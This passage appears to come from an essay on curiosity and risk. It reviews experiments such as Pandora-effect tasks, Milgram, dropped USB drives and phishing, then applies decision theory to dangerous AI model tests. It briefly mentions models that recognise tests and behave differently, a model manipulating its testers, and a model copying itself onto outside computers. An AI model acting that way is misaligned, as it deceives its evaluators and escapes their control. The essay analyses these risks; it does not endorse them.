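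People accepted fewer gambles as a shock became more likely, and more gambles when they were more curious. Curiosity about a trick affected their decisions about as much as desire for a particular food did. Each person judged 45 tricks, so the result mostly reflects differences between tricks rather than between bold and timid people. Boredom is also an unlikely explanation, because the solutions came only at the end, too late to make the session more interesting.

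Lau and colleagues tested whether curious people took more gambles because they thought their odds were better. They asked another 29 people to estimate their chance of winning before deciding. People who were more curious again accepted more gambles, but they did not give higher estimates. The evidence was more than a hundred to one in favour of a model in which curiosity had no effect on the estimates.

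These participants saw the risk accurately and took it anyway, which is closer to the strong claim than anything in the insect experiment. But they could see the odds on a wheel. The tester from the first section must guess from a few unusual lines in a log how likely her model is to attack a stranger's computer, which leaves much more room for wishful thinking. An experiment with visible odds can't rule out wishful thinking as a reason for her decision.

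Another 61 people did the task in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions instead of magic tricks. Curiosity again raised acceptance, though less than hunger did. The researchers suggest that hunger had the larger effect because the scanner group had become hungrier during the longer preparations. They interpret the scans as a sign of incentive salience.

The design has some weaknesses. A participant who has just rated her curiosity 7 out of 7 may feel that she ought to gamble. The researchers also measured curiosity rather than assigning it, so the tricks that made people curious may have appealed to them in other ways. Participants wore electrodes throughout, but nobody received a shock during or after the task. In the later experiments, 89% of participants rated their expectation of a shock at 3 or more out of 5, so most took the threat fairly seriously. Still, each lost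 gamble only made a longer shock somewhat more likely, so the risk they accepted was small and vague.

In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) had forty people watch coin flips in which each side was worth a different sum of money. The participants could accept low, moderate or high pain to learn the result immediately. They were willing to accept pain for information that was of no use to them.

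### Pictures that are certain to be unpleasant

A student who clicks a yellow pen can hope that it is harmless. In *Uncertainty drives exploration of negative information across younger and older adults*, Yagi, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2023) ruled out that possibility by adapting the insect task so that people always knew whether a covered picture would be unpleasant and were uncertain only about what it showed. In the known condition, the cover might read "mosquito", and a picture of a mosquito followed. In the uncertain condition, it might read "Something like (but not) a mosquito", and the picture might be of a cockroach. People who declined to look saw a blank screen for the same three seconds, so skipping pictures didn't end the session sooner.

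The 35 students in Study 1 viewed 47% of the unpleasant pictures when they didn't know the animal and 32% when they did. For neutral animals the figures were 89% and 87%, a difference that could easily be chance. Study 2 repeated the procedure with students and older adults. In Studies 3 and 4, people had to choose one of two covered pictures, so they could avoid the unpleasant one by picking the nicer one. In total, 407 people took part.

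| Study | Participants | Unpleasant pictures viewed, animal unknown | Unpleasant pictures viewed, animal known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 students | 47% | 32% |
| 2 | 48 students | 29% | 28% |
| 2 | 48 older adults | 47% | 34% |
| 3 | 48 students | 28% | 22% |
| 3 | 48 older adults | 24% | 17% |
| 4 | 180 adults aged 18 to 78 | 29% | 23% |

The effect is fairly consistent, but it is small in the later studies and absent among the students in Study 2. Those students followed almost the same procedure as the students in Study 1, so this was a failed replication within the same paper. Yagi and colleagues acknowledge the inconsistency when discussing Study 2, but in their general discussion they say that younger adults showed the effect across all four studies. They did not preregister any of the experiments, so they had not publicly fixed their hypotheses and analyses beforehand.

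They conclude that uncertainty makes people seek out unpleasant information in particular. If true, this would be uncomfortable for anyone who runs dangerous tests, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the basic effect. People in Study 1 already looked at nearly nine in ten of the neutral pictures, which left little room for uncertainty to raise the figure. People also usually avoided unpleasant pictures, and declined more than half of them even in the uncertain condition of Study 1.

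Participants also filled in questionnaires about how curious they were and how much they liked excitement. Their answers did not predict who would look at unpleasant pictures under uncertainty in any of the four studies. The researchers say the samples may have been too small to detect a link. But older adults described themselves as less curious or less fond of excitement than younger people did, and uncertainty affected their choices at least as much. These results give a company little reason to trust a questionnaire to screen out recklessly curious testers.

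People sometimes want to see an unpleasant thing even when they know what it is. Psychologists call the wish to look at death, violence or harm morbid curiosity. In *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* (Oosterwijk, Snoek and colleagues, 2020), participants read short descriptions of photographs and chose whether to see each one. The unpleasant descriptions included a soldier kicking a civilian in the head, and the pleasant ones included children throwing petals at a wedding. The 27 people with a free choice asked to see 80.6% of the unpleasant photographs and 94.8% of the pleasant ones. They reported following their curiosity more when they chose unpleasant photographs than when they chose pleasant ones.

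The 80.6% probably somewhat overestimates the rate for people in general, because the researchers excluded participants who rarely asked to see anything. Participants who refused also saw a blurred version of the photograph, which may have made them more curious. Even so, the figure is far above those for unpleasant animals. Oosterwijk and colleagues report that in earlier work, people chose scenes of violence between humans more often than attacking animals or mutilated bodies shown without context. They suggest that harmful events are rarer and more complicated than pleasant ones, so there is more to learn from them. The same is true of an AI system's worst behaviour, which is a good reason to study it as well as a source of morbid curiosity.

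### Boredom, exploration and mistrust

Students in a waiting room may click pens because they are bored. Scientific American points out that boredom alone can't explain why the students with yellow pens clicked more in the first pen experiment, since everyone was waiting in the same way. But the yellow pens were unpredictable, which may have made them better at relieving boredom.

Wilson and colleagues (2014) left 55 students alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. The students had already felt the shock, and 76% of them had said they would pay to avoid feeling it again. Yet 45% pressed the button, one of them 190 times. Wilson's group concluded that people find it so hard to entertain themselves by thinking that many prefer a shock.

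*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) tested that conclusion in four experiments with 254 people. The researchers adjusted the shock for each person until it was slightly painful. In the first two experiments, they provided separate buttons for a familiar shock, a weaker one, a stronger one and one of random strength. People who only wanted a distraction from their thoughts should have kept to the weakest, but in the first experiment most tried all four. In the third experiment, one button did nothing, and 88% of the participants still gave themselves shocks. In the fourth, giving some people a list of pleasant subjects to think about made no clear difference.

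Eder and colleagues found that people pressed most in the first few minutes and then less and less, whereas boredom should have made them press more over time. Yagi and colleagues similarly found that uncertainty had no more effect in the second half of their task than in the first. Neither result rules out boredom, since some people are bored from the start, but boredom doesn't look like the main cause.

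Many of the people who shocked themselves said afterwards that they were curious how the shocks would feel. Others mistrusted the set-up and pressed the buttons to see whether they worked as the researchers had said. Students in the pen experiments may have had the same suspicion. If so, the measured effect was probably smaller than the real one, because a student who doubts the stickers will be uncertain about the green and red pens too.

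If people press to learn how the shocks feel, they should press less once they know, so in the second experiment everyone tried each shock beforehand. The share who later shocked themselves fell from 89% (62 of 70 people) in the first experiment to 80% (47 of 59). The paper reports this drop as statistically significant, but its test appears to treat the percentage from the first experiment as an exact figure. Comparing the two groups directly puts the probability of a drop this large arising by chance at roughly 8% to 13%. People who had tried the shocks were perhaps slightly less likely to press at all, but the median number of shocks rose from 10 to 22.

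People showed no preference for the random button, which is stronger evidence against the Pandora effect. One possible reason is that clicking a yellow pen once reveals whether it has a battery. The random button picks a new strength each time, so there is no fixed answer to discover, and even after twenty presses a person can't predict the next one. If that explains the difference, people want to find something out and care little for unpredictability itself. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

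Exploration is harder to separate from curiosity. People in an unfamiliar room may try everything once because knowing how things work is usually useful, and Eder and colleagues describe the habit of pressing all four buttons this way. They would be seeking instrumental information, or at least acting on a habit that normally brings it. This explains the first few presses better than the hundreds that some participants made. One person pressed 605 times in 15 minutes, and the researchers think this person may have been testing their own limits.

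Reactance, the urge to do something because it is forbidden, can't explain much in these experiments. The students had permission to click the pens, and Eder's instructions stressed that pressing was up to the participant. Pandora was disobeying an order, and a tester whose manager had told her to leave the connection closed would be in the same position. The experiments don't show how much stronger such an order would make the temptation.

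### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the pen experiments, so the best-known evidence comes from a single team. The closest thing to a replication of the noise experiment is *Uncertain world* (Ryan, Dodd and FitzGibbon, 2024), a preregistered study of 133 children aged 8 to 12. The children played at home on a computer, with the same arrangement of 48 buttons, in four one-minute rounds. They pressed 18.8 buttons per round when most buttons were uncertain and 18.3 when most had labels.

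That difference of half a press is barely statistically significant and far smaller than the 11-click gap Hsee and Ruan found. The game may have been a poor test. Each sound blocked the other buttons for two seconds, so nobody could press more than 30 times in a round, and the children said they felt only slightly less sure about the sounds when most buttons had question marks. In half of all rounds they said they were "very happy" about pressing, so the unpleasant noises can't have worried them much.

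The children's choices suggest that uncertainty wasn't the main attraction. When only four of the 48 buttons had labels, those four received 31% of the presses, compared with 22% when only four had question marks. Children were drawn to whichever buttons were scarce, and more so when these were the labelled, predictable ones. Ryan and colleagues also found that children whose parents rated them as more curious pressed no more buttons than the others, consistent with the failure of the questionnaires in Yagi's studies.

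*Stimulation uncertainty reveals distinct mechanisms of sensation seeking and impulsivity* reports the opposite of the Pandora effect. On average, uncertainty about the stimulation they would receive put people off, though it put off thrill-seekers less and impulsive people more. The finding about impulsive people is surprising if one thinks of the student with the pens as someone who acts before thinking. The conflict with the Pandora effect suggests that results depend heavily on the task, and perhaps on whether a choice offers an answer or only a less predictable experience.

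The finding that people will accept something unpleasant to get useless information is therefore well supported, since it holds for magic tricks, coin flips and photographs as well as pens. It is much less certain whether uncertainty reliably makes people choose unpleasant things, or how large the effect is. The first published effects were large, but bigger or preregistered studies have mostly found small ones.

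### How mild the harms were

Nobody in these experiments risked an injury. Lau and colleagues threatened people with a shock that was "uncomfortable yet non-painful". Eder and colleagues used painful shocks, but capped the current for ethical reasons and excluded people with heart disease. The animal pictures were so mild that people who looked at more of the unpleasant ones under uncertainty were not reliably in a worse mood afterwards. Yagi and colleagues warn against applying their result to information with greater personal consequences.

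Participants also had good reason to feel safe. Most people would assume that someone at the university had checked that the pens weren't dangerous. A student who clicks a yellow pen may expect a shock and still be sure that nothing bad will happen to her. In that case, her click shows trust in the laboratory as much as willingness to be harmed. An AI tester may similarly trust her company's safeguards, but nobody has limited the damage her model could do.

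People are less interested in useless answers when finding out carries more risk or costs more money. In Lau's experiments, they turned down more gambles when a shock was more likely. *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* found the same pattern with money. Participants could give up part of their winnings to learn a lottery result early, although they could not use the information. They chose to learn it on 44% of trials, sacrificing 2.9% of the available winnings on average, and chose it less often the more it cost. If curiosity weakens this readily as the risk or cost grows, the prospect of serious harm could easily outweigh it.

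But the answers in these experiments were also trivial. A tester may care much more about whether her model would attack a stranger's computer than participants cared about whether a pen had a battery. Her curiosity may grow with the stakes, as people's did in Golman's puzzle experiments. No one knows whether it would grow as fast as the danger, and experimenters can't ethically test this by offering people a real chance of disaster.

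## When the harm falls on other people

A student who clicks a yellow pen to find out whether it gives a shock risks hurting only herself. A tester who connects her model to the internet to see what it does also gets an answer, but if the model attacks somebody's computer, a stranger has to deal with the damage.

This difference could make the tester more or less reckless than the student. People feel their own pain but have to imagine other people's, and the tester may never learn whose computer her model broke into. If only a dislike of shocks held the students back, she has less to restrain her. But most people think it wrong to hurt somebody who hasn't agreed to it, which might restrain her in a way it didn't restrain the students, who were risking only their own hands. The pen experiments therefore give little idea of what she would do, however well they measured the students' curiosity.

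### Who learns and who gets hurt

In eavesdropping experiments that FitzGibbon and colleagues cite, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found that people were keener to get unwelcome information for themselves than for someone else. Their 2009 paper, *The Paradox of Alypius and the Pursuit of Unwanted Information*, is named after a friend of St Augustine whose companions dragged him to a gladiator fight. He kept his eyes shut until the crowd roared, then looked and couldn't stop watching.

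The comparison changed both whose curiosity was satisfied and who felt bad afterwards. When the information was for the participant, both happened to the participant, and when it was for someone else, both happened to that person. A tester satisfies her own curiosity while a stranger suffers the harm, so the comparison doesn't show that curiosity would weaken in her case.

Someone deciding what another person should hear has no curiosity of her own to satisfy, so she may just ask whether the news would help that person. If that explains the result, people resist curiosity better when the answer is for someone else, but this gives no reason to think they also resist it better when someone else would bear the harm. Alypius is a poor model for the tester because the gladiators would have fought whether or not he looked.

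### Killing a fish for science

In experiments on obedience, the harm falls on someone else. For *Sacrificing Animals in the Name of Scientific Authority* (2021), Laurent Bègue and Kevin Vezirian asked people to give a toxic drug to a 53-centimetre fish in a tank across the room. The fish was a robot, but participants thought it was alive. The researchers told them that the experiment was part of research on Alzheimer's disease, that the drug might improve learning, and that high doses would be painful and deadly.

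Each participant had twelve buttons, each of which added a dose to the water. Labels gave the chance that the fish would die, which rose from zero at the first button to 33% at the third, 50% at the sixth, 75% at the ninth and 100% at the twelfth. Participants could see and hear the fish's heartbeat on a monitor. If they hesitated, an assistant asked them to carry on. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Bègue and Vezirian report that 28% of participants refused to begin and about 44% gave all twelve doses, so roughly six in ten of those who began continued to the last dose. About half of those who refused at some stage did so before the first dose, although its label put the risk of death at zero.

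These people carried on after seeing the odds of killing an animal, but their choice doesn't clearly support the strong claim that curiosity makes people accept net harm. Many of them may have thought that progress against Alzheimer's was worth the death of a fish, in which case they didn't expect net harm. It is also doubtful that they pressed the buttons to find anything out. Some may have wondered whether the drug was working, since they watched the fish perform a supposed learning task, but the published accounts don't mention any measure of such curiosity.

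Bègue and Vezirian did vary participants' regard for science. In an experiment with 150 people, half first wrote about what was important about science, what they liked about it and what they had in common with scientists. The other half wrote about problems with science, what they disliked about it and how they differed from scientists. Those who had written in favour of science were more willing to continue, even though they could see signs of the fish's distress, as Faunalytics' *Scientific Authority Increases Support For Animal Experimentation* points out.

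The experiment had no group that wrote about something unrelated, so praise may have encouraged people to continue, or criticism may have encouraged them to stop. Either way, the experiment is about loyalty to science, and a person can think science is important without caring how one particular fish responds to one drug.

Participants also gave more doses if they more strongly believed that humans are worth more than other species, or more strongly favoured hierarchy between social groups. The stranger in the tester's case is human, which should make the tester more careful than the participants were with the fish. But she can't see him, whereas the fish was in the same room as the participants and connected to a heart monitor.

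### Obedience and loyalty in Milgram's experiments

Bègue and Vezirian modelled their procedure on Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every mistake he made in a memory test. Each shock was to be stronger than the last, rising in 30 steps to 450 volts. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts. Milgram thought that people who submit to an authority stop feeling responsible for their actions and see themselves as its instruments.

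Alex Haslam, Stephen Reicher and their colleagues think the participants were more willing than that. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* gives an early version of their view, based on a study in which they randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. The men did not automatically conform to these roles, and they acted as members of their group only if they identified with it. This work led to the theory of engaged followership, which holds that Milgram's participants continued because they believed in the scientific project and trusted the experimenter to know what it required. *Shock Treatment* describes the participants as torn between the experimenter, who represented science, and the victim, an ordinary member of the public like themselves.

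*Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence for this. In interviews after Milgram's experiment, 11 of 46 participants said without prompting that they had continued because they were convinced it was important. Obedience fell to 48% when Milgram moved from Yale University to commercial premises in Bridgeport, and to 20% when the person in charge had no academic affiliation. The fall at Bridgeport is weak evidence by itself, because Milgram tested only 40 people there and a difference that size could well be due to chance.

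Birney and colleagues also ran their own experiments online. Participants saw photographs of 30 groups, starting with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family walking in a park, and had to choose an insulting word for each. They could stop whenever they liked. In the first experiment, 198 postgraduates got through 22.8 pictures on average if they thought the task served neuroscience, and 18.1 if they thought it served social science. A second experiment also showed a difference, but a third, in late 2020, did not, perhaps because the pandemic had raised people's opinion of social science. Calling a family in a photograph lazy hardly hurts anyone, so the results are weak evidence about real harm.

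Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, call the evidence for the theory very weak and defend an explanation close to Milgram's. They point to a study in which people read descriptions of the different versions of Milgram's experiment and estimated how far each would make participants identify with the experimenter and with the victim. Obedience was generally higher in versions where these readers expected more identification with the experimenter. But in one version where the readers expected participants to identify more with the victim, 62.5% of participants obeyed fully. This exception counts against the theory but doesn't refute it, since the general pattern can still hold. A more basic problem, which *Shock Treatment* acknowledges, is that Milgram never measured identification, so all the identification figures are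 estimates made long afterwards.

Grzyb and Dolinski also cite an experiment in which people obeyed instructions to hurt someone just as much when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test as when they thought they were helping science. Loyalty to science therefore can't be essential to this kind of obedience.

Another possibility is that they are afraid of a confrontation. In versions of Milgram's experiment where stopping meant defying the experimenter to his face, 55% of participants obeyed fully on average, compared with 11% where it didn't. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, supporters of engaged followership examined how identification with science affected participants' stress and their efforts to help the victim. They found a more complicated pattern than expected and did not count it as support for the theory.

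Neither side thinks that curiosity explains the shocks, and one of Milgram's results suggests that it had little to do with them. When participants chose the strength of each shock themselves, 38 of 40 never went above 150 volts, the level at which the victim first demanded his release. They could have pressed a switch to find out how he would react to 300 volts. This is some reassurance about the tester, but it is limited because she can't guess what her model will do. Milgram's participants could easily guess that a stronger shock would bring louder protests.

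A person loyal to science might continue an experiment even if only someone else would see the result, but a merely curious person would have no reason to. An AI tester may well have both motives. If she believes that her work makes AI safer, she may find it easier to accept a risk to a stranger, and unlike curiosity, that belief won't fade once she knows the answer. This is conjecture, but it is a reason for investigators not to assume that a tester who took risks "for research" was curious.

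### Lost USB drives and party photographs

Security researchers have studied curiosity outside the laboratory because attackers exploit it. A USB drive from a stranger may carry software that takes over a computer and gives the attacker a way into the owner's organisation. Someone who plugs it in therefore also puts colleagues at risk.

Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues dropped 297 USB drives around the University of Illinois in April 2015 for their study *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*. Each file on the drives loaded an image from the researchers' server when someone opened it, which let the researchers detect the opening. People took 290 of the drives and opened files on 135 (45% of those dropped), the first within six minutes. The researchers offered them $10 to fill in a survey. Of the 62 people who gave valid responses, 42 (68%) said they had wanted to return the drive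 and 11 (18%) said they were curious.

Tischer and colleagues warn that people probably exaggerated their helpfulness, so the real share may be higher than 18%. They also looked at which files people opened first. The drives that seemed to belong to a private individual held holiday photographs and a CV, the obvious place to look for the owner's name. The researchers write that nearly half of users opened a photograph first, and conclude that curiosity had overcome their good intentions. But in the detailed figures, 13 of the 33 people who opened these drives and agreed to take part began with a photograph, and 14 began with the CV. A helpful person might also look at the photographs hoping to recognise a face.

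The labels on the drives are further evidence that curiosity wasn't the main reason. Some drives were labelled "confidential" and others were labelled as containing the solutions to final exams. People opened 50% of these drives and 45% of the unlabelled ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They opened only 29% of the drives with a return address, as you would expect if many of them just wanted to find the owner, although that result could also be due to chance.

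Most survey respondents had taken no precautions, and several thought the files were safer than they were. People who hadn't noticed the danger can't have accepted it. A few had noticed it, including one who wrote, "I sacrificed a university computer." Five of the 62 respondents had used either university equipment or a personal computer they were prepared to lose. At least some of these people recognised the danger and passed it on to their university, which is close to what the tester does. But the researchers don't report whether these people acted out of curiosity or to find the owner.

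Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017), in *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, tested whether people would click on a suspicious link. In January 2014 they wrote to 1,255 people, most of them students at German universities, under invented names. The message linked to photographs of a New Year's Eve party and asked the reader not to share them with anyone who hadn't been there. Of the 975 people emailed, 20% clicked, and of the 280 messaged on Facebook, 42.5% did.

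In a later survey, 117 people said they had clicked and explained why. Curiosity was the most common reason, named by 40 of them (34%). They said they knew the photographs couldn't be for them but wanted to see something funny or private. Twenty-one wanted to know why they had received the message, or to correct the mistake. If these reasons also count as curiosity, it motivated between 34% and 52% of the 117, depending on how many people were in both groups.

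These shares are rough. The server recorded 313 people clicking, and 57% of all participants answered the survey. If people who clicked had been as likely to answer as the rest, about 180 of them would have answered. Some had probably forgotten that they clicked, or preferred not to admit it. Benenson and colleagues add that people often don't know the real reasons for what they do.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing curiosity against harm to someone else, because looking at strangers' private photographs is a small wrong to the people in them. Of the 502 people who said they hadn't clicked, 28 (5.6%) mentioned other people's privacy, so respect for others does restrain some people. But far more said they didn't know the sender or suspected a fraud, which are mainly reasons to protect oneself.

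Benenson and colleagues also cite an experiment using flyers with suspicious QR codes, in which 64% of the people who scanned a code and answered a survey gave curiosity as their reason. The share was much higher than for the USB drives, perhaps because people have little reason to scan a code on a flyer except to find out what it is, while they might plug in a lost drive to return it to its owner. In both experiments, the researchers could question only people who had taken the risk, and many others may have been just as curious but walked past.

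*Real or bogus* connects this kind of behaviour to the laboratory measures of curiosity. Participants could pay to learn which of several lotteries had determined their earnings, and 55% were willing to pay something even though the information was useless to them. Those willing to pay more did worse on a computer security quiz. This suggests that curious people might be easier to deceive, but the quiz didn't test how participants behave when tempted with a secret. People who pay for useless information may also be careless in general.

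### From students to AI staff

None of these experiments varied both how curious people were and who would get hurt, but a modified pen experiment could. One group of students would each sit in view of a partner who appeared to receive the shocks but was an actor, as in Milgram's experiments. A second group would take the shocks themselves. In each group, some students would get labelled pens and others would get pens that might or might not be live. If the unlabelled pens were as tempting when the partner appeared to take the shocks, the Pandora effect would hold even when students thought the harm fell on someone else.

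Such an experiment would need one more group, whose members could shock the partner but would never learn whether a pen had worked. Any clicking in this group would have to come from boredom, spite or something other than curiosity. The results would show whether curiosity can overcome concern for another person when the harm is mild, but not how a professional behaves when the harm could be serious.

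Milgram's experiments are the most relevant to serious harm. Many of his participants believed they were badly hurting someone, so high stakes alone don't stop people who are following instructions. But when Milgram left the choice to them, nearly all of them kept the shocks low. An AI tester may be in either position. If her manager has ordered the test, obedience could lead her to take serious risks even if she isn't curious. If she decides for herself, the experiments suggest she will be more careful, provided she pictures the victim.

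A tester may not picture the stranger whose computer she could harm over the internet, and she has no bond with him that might make her hesitate. Grzyb and Dolinski studied whether such a bond reduces obedience by having some participants teach the victim the material before testing him. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to complete a shortened series of shocks, compared with 4 of the 40 who had only tested him. This difference could be due to chance, but those who had taught him also needed more prompting to continue, a difference that was statistically significant.

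Her training might protect her, but the field studies give little reason to count on it. The people who plugged in USB drives had about the same knowledge of computer security as a comparison group from the same university. They differed more clearly in their liking for risky recreation, which suggests that thrill-seeking played a part. Thirteen of the people who clicked on the party photographs said they had relied on technical protection such as antivirus software or the university's network. A tester who knows her company's safeguards well may rely on them in the same way, which would be more justified if the safeguards work.

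Professional duties could also make people more careful. Of the 54 drives returned to Tischer and colleagues, 36 had never been in a computer, and most of the people who returned drives were IT staff or looked after lost property. They had a procedure to follow and no personal use for the contents. But an AI tester's job is to find out what her model does, so her duty usually requires what her curiosity makes her want to do.

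| What probably carries over to AI staff | What these studies leave untested |
|---|---|
| People will accept mild harm to themselves to satisfy curiosity. | Whether they will accept harm to a stranger for the same reason |
| Kruger and Evans found a weaker pull towards bad news when it was for someone else. | What happens when one person gets the answer and another gets hurt |
| Regard for science can make people more willing to harm an animal. | Whether curiosity adds anything, and whether the result holds for human victims |
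| Some people take risks with computers out of curiosity: 11 of 62 in Tischer's survey and 40 of 117 in Benenson's. | How many of them understood the danger, and whether they would have acted without the curiosity |
| Ordinary knowledge of computer security doesn't reliably prevent risky behaviour. | Whether specialist training, colleagues and the fear of blame do |

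## When a dangerous test is worth running

A tester's curiosity has led her to a bad decision only if the test she ran was a bad idea, so criticising her requires a standard for judging the test itself. The usual standard, from decision theory, is that a dangerous test is worth running if what the company expects to gain from knowing the result outweighs the harm the test is likely to do, both to the company and to strangers.

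The gain from knowing is the value of information:

*value of information = expected utility of the best action after the result, averaged over the possible results − expected utility of the best action now*

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### A model with a 4% chance of being dangerous

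Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a model. Releasing it will bring a gain of 10 if it is safe and a loss of 200 if it is dangerous, and withholding it gives 0 either way. The company puts the chance of danger at 4%, so releasing the model now is worth

0.96 × 10 − 0.04 × 200 = 1.6

That is better than 0, so a company with no way to learn more should release it. Now suppose the company can first run a test that always gives the right answer. It will release the model after a good result and withhold it after a bad one, which is worth

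0.96 × 10 + 0.04 × 0 = 9.6

The test is therefore worth 9.6 − 1.6 = 8. If the test itself has a 1% chance of causing the loss of 200, running it carries an expected loss of 2. This is less than 8, so the company should run it.

The company should accept any risk of an accident below 4%. Without the test, it would release the model and face a 4% chance of disaster, so a test with a 1% chance of disaster makes the world safer. But this is true only if the company would otherwise release the model. If it would have withheld the model, the test increases the risk.

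The table shows how the answer changes with the chance that the model is dangerous. It assumes that a safe model never causes an accident during the test and that a dangerous one causes an accident a quarter of the time. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 4%, the risk of an accident is 1%, the same as before.

| Chance of danger | Best choice without a test | Value of that choice | Value after a perfect test | What the test is worth | What the test costs |
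|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Release | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4% | Release | 1.6 | 9.6 | 8 | 2 |
| 10% | Withhold | 0 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| 30% | Withhold | 0 | 7 | 7 | 15 |

Without a test, the company should stop releasing models once the chance of danger passes about 4.8%. Above about 17%, it should withhold the model without testing it. Yet if curiosity grows with uncertainty, as it does in Golman's model, a tester will be most curious about the AI model in the last row, which she should not test.

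These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones for a real model. Häggström (2025) notes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that there are no reliable estimates of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Real tests are also far from perfect. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests generally can't rule out a harmful capability, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. In the original example, a test that catches half of all dangerous models and never flags a safe one is worth 4 instead of 8. If it catches fewer than a quarter of them, it is worth less than the 2 it costs.

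### Why free evidence should never make a decision worse

The tester might reply that she doesn't need to do these sums because it is always better to know. A theorem comes close to supporting her. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that gathering evidence can never lower the expected utility of an ideally rational person deciding alone, if gathering it uses no resources and does no harm.

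Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. Someone who waits for the result can pick the best action for each result, instead of having to pick one action now for all of them. She could still choose the same action whatever the result, so waiting can't be worse, and it is better if there is any chance that the result will change her choice. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces another to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

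The theorem has conditions that a dangerous test can easily break. One is that running the test must not affect the choice that follows. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago. An AI test in which the model copied itself onto outside computers would break the same condition, because the company could no longer withhold the model.

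Knowing the answer may also spoil something. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and is better off not learning who the novel's villain is.

The theorem also assumes that people respond sensibly to what they learn. A tester who knows that one surprising log will tempt her into a riskier test can't rely on it. Neither can a company that has promised to act on a weak result. Suppose the chance of danger is 10% and a free test catches only half of all dangerous models. A model that passes still has about a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, so the company should withhold it. If the company has committed itself to releasing any model that passes, its expected utility is

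0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −1

It would have done better not to test. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a similar result for cautious people who don't know the exact probabilities and judge each option by its worst plausible average outcome. Free information can hurt them only if they have to act on it.

### When the result itself is dangerous

Good's theorem is about one person, but other people may learn the result too. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The exact commands that a model used to break into a computer would be a "data hazard" in Bostrom's terms, because a criminal could copy them. The news that such an attack is possible can itself be an "idea hazard", because others learn from it that the attack is worth trying. Even when every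 fact is already public, a report that singles out the most damaging attacks saves an attacker the trouble of searching for them.

Rivals may also react. Bostrom considers a country so far ahead in weapons that it faces little threat. If it invents the next generation early, its secrets will eventually leak, and both it and its rivals may develop more destructive weapons sooner than they otherwise would have. An AI company that discovered a striking new capability in a test could set off a similar race, even if it had no plans to use the capability.

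Suppose, in the same example, that the log of a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of leaking, and that a leak would do as much harm as releasing the model. The expected loss rises by 0.04 × 0.1 × 200 = 0.8, to 2.8, and the test is still well worth running.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how common such harms are, and he thinks the best response is often to carry on as if they didn't exist, because ignorance is frequently more dangerous. He also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. A company with an embarrassing result would have a reason to call it hazardous. But Bostrom also expects scholars to be biased in favour of their own fields, and suggests that outsiders should help decide which knowledge to pursue if society becomes more selective about it.

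### Very large harms and people who never agreed

Häggström recalls that before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists could not completely rule out that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". When the possible loss is that large, the whole calculation depends on a tiny probability that nobody can measure. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström thinks such a figure deserves very serious weight but shouldn't settle the matter alone, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

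He also argues that a test is already a kind of release, because the testers have to use the model. A model that is very good at manipulating people may manipulate the testers. The company would need to rule this out before testing, but it needs the tests to find out. A company therefore can't assume that a test is much safer than a release just because only its own staff are involved.

Adding up gains and losses also ignores who gets which. Häggström compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, except that the driver asks his passengers first. Häggström doubts that medicine's rule of informed consent can work for projects that affect everybody, because giving each person a veto would stop nearly all of them. He calls for democratic approval instead. Consent is a bigger problem for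 releases than for many tests. A tester who wants to know whether her model would attack a stranger's computer can often find someone who will let it attack theirs.

### Comparing a dangerous test with a safer one

A test can be better than no test and still be the wrong one to run. Suppose the company could use an offline simulation that carries no risk and catches three quarters of dangerous models, which would make it worth 6. The perfect live test is worth 8 before subtracting 2 for its risk, so its net value is also 6 and it is no better than the simulation.

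The company would do best to run the simulation first and the live test only on a model that passes. The simulation reduces the chance that a dangerous model reaches the live test from 4% to 1%. Catching a dangerous model in the live test is worth another 2. If a quarter of such models cause an accident during the live test, the added loss is only 0.5, and the two tests together are worth 7.5. This assumes that dangerous models that pass the simulation are no more destructive than those that fail it, which may be optimistic, since fooling a simulation could take some skill.

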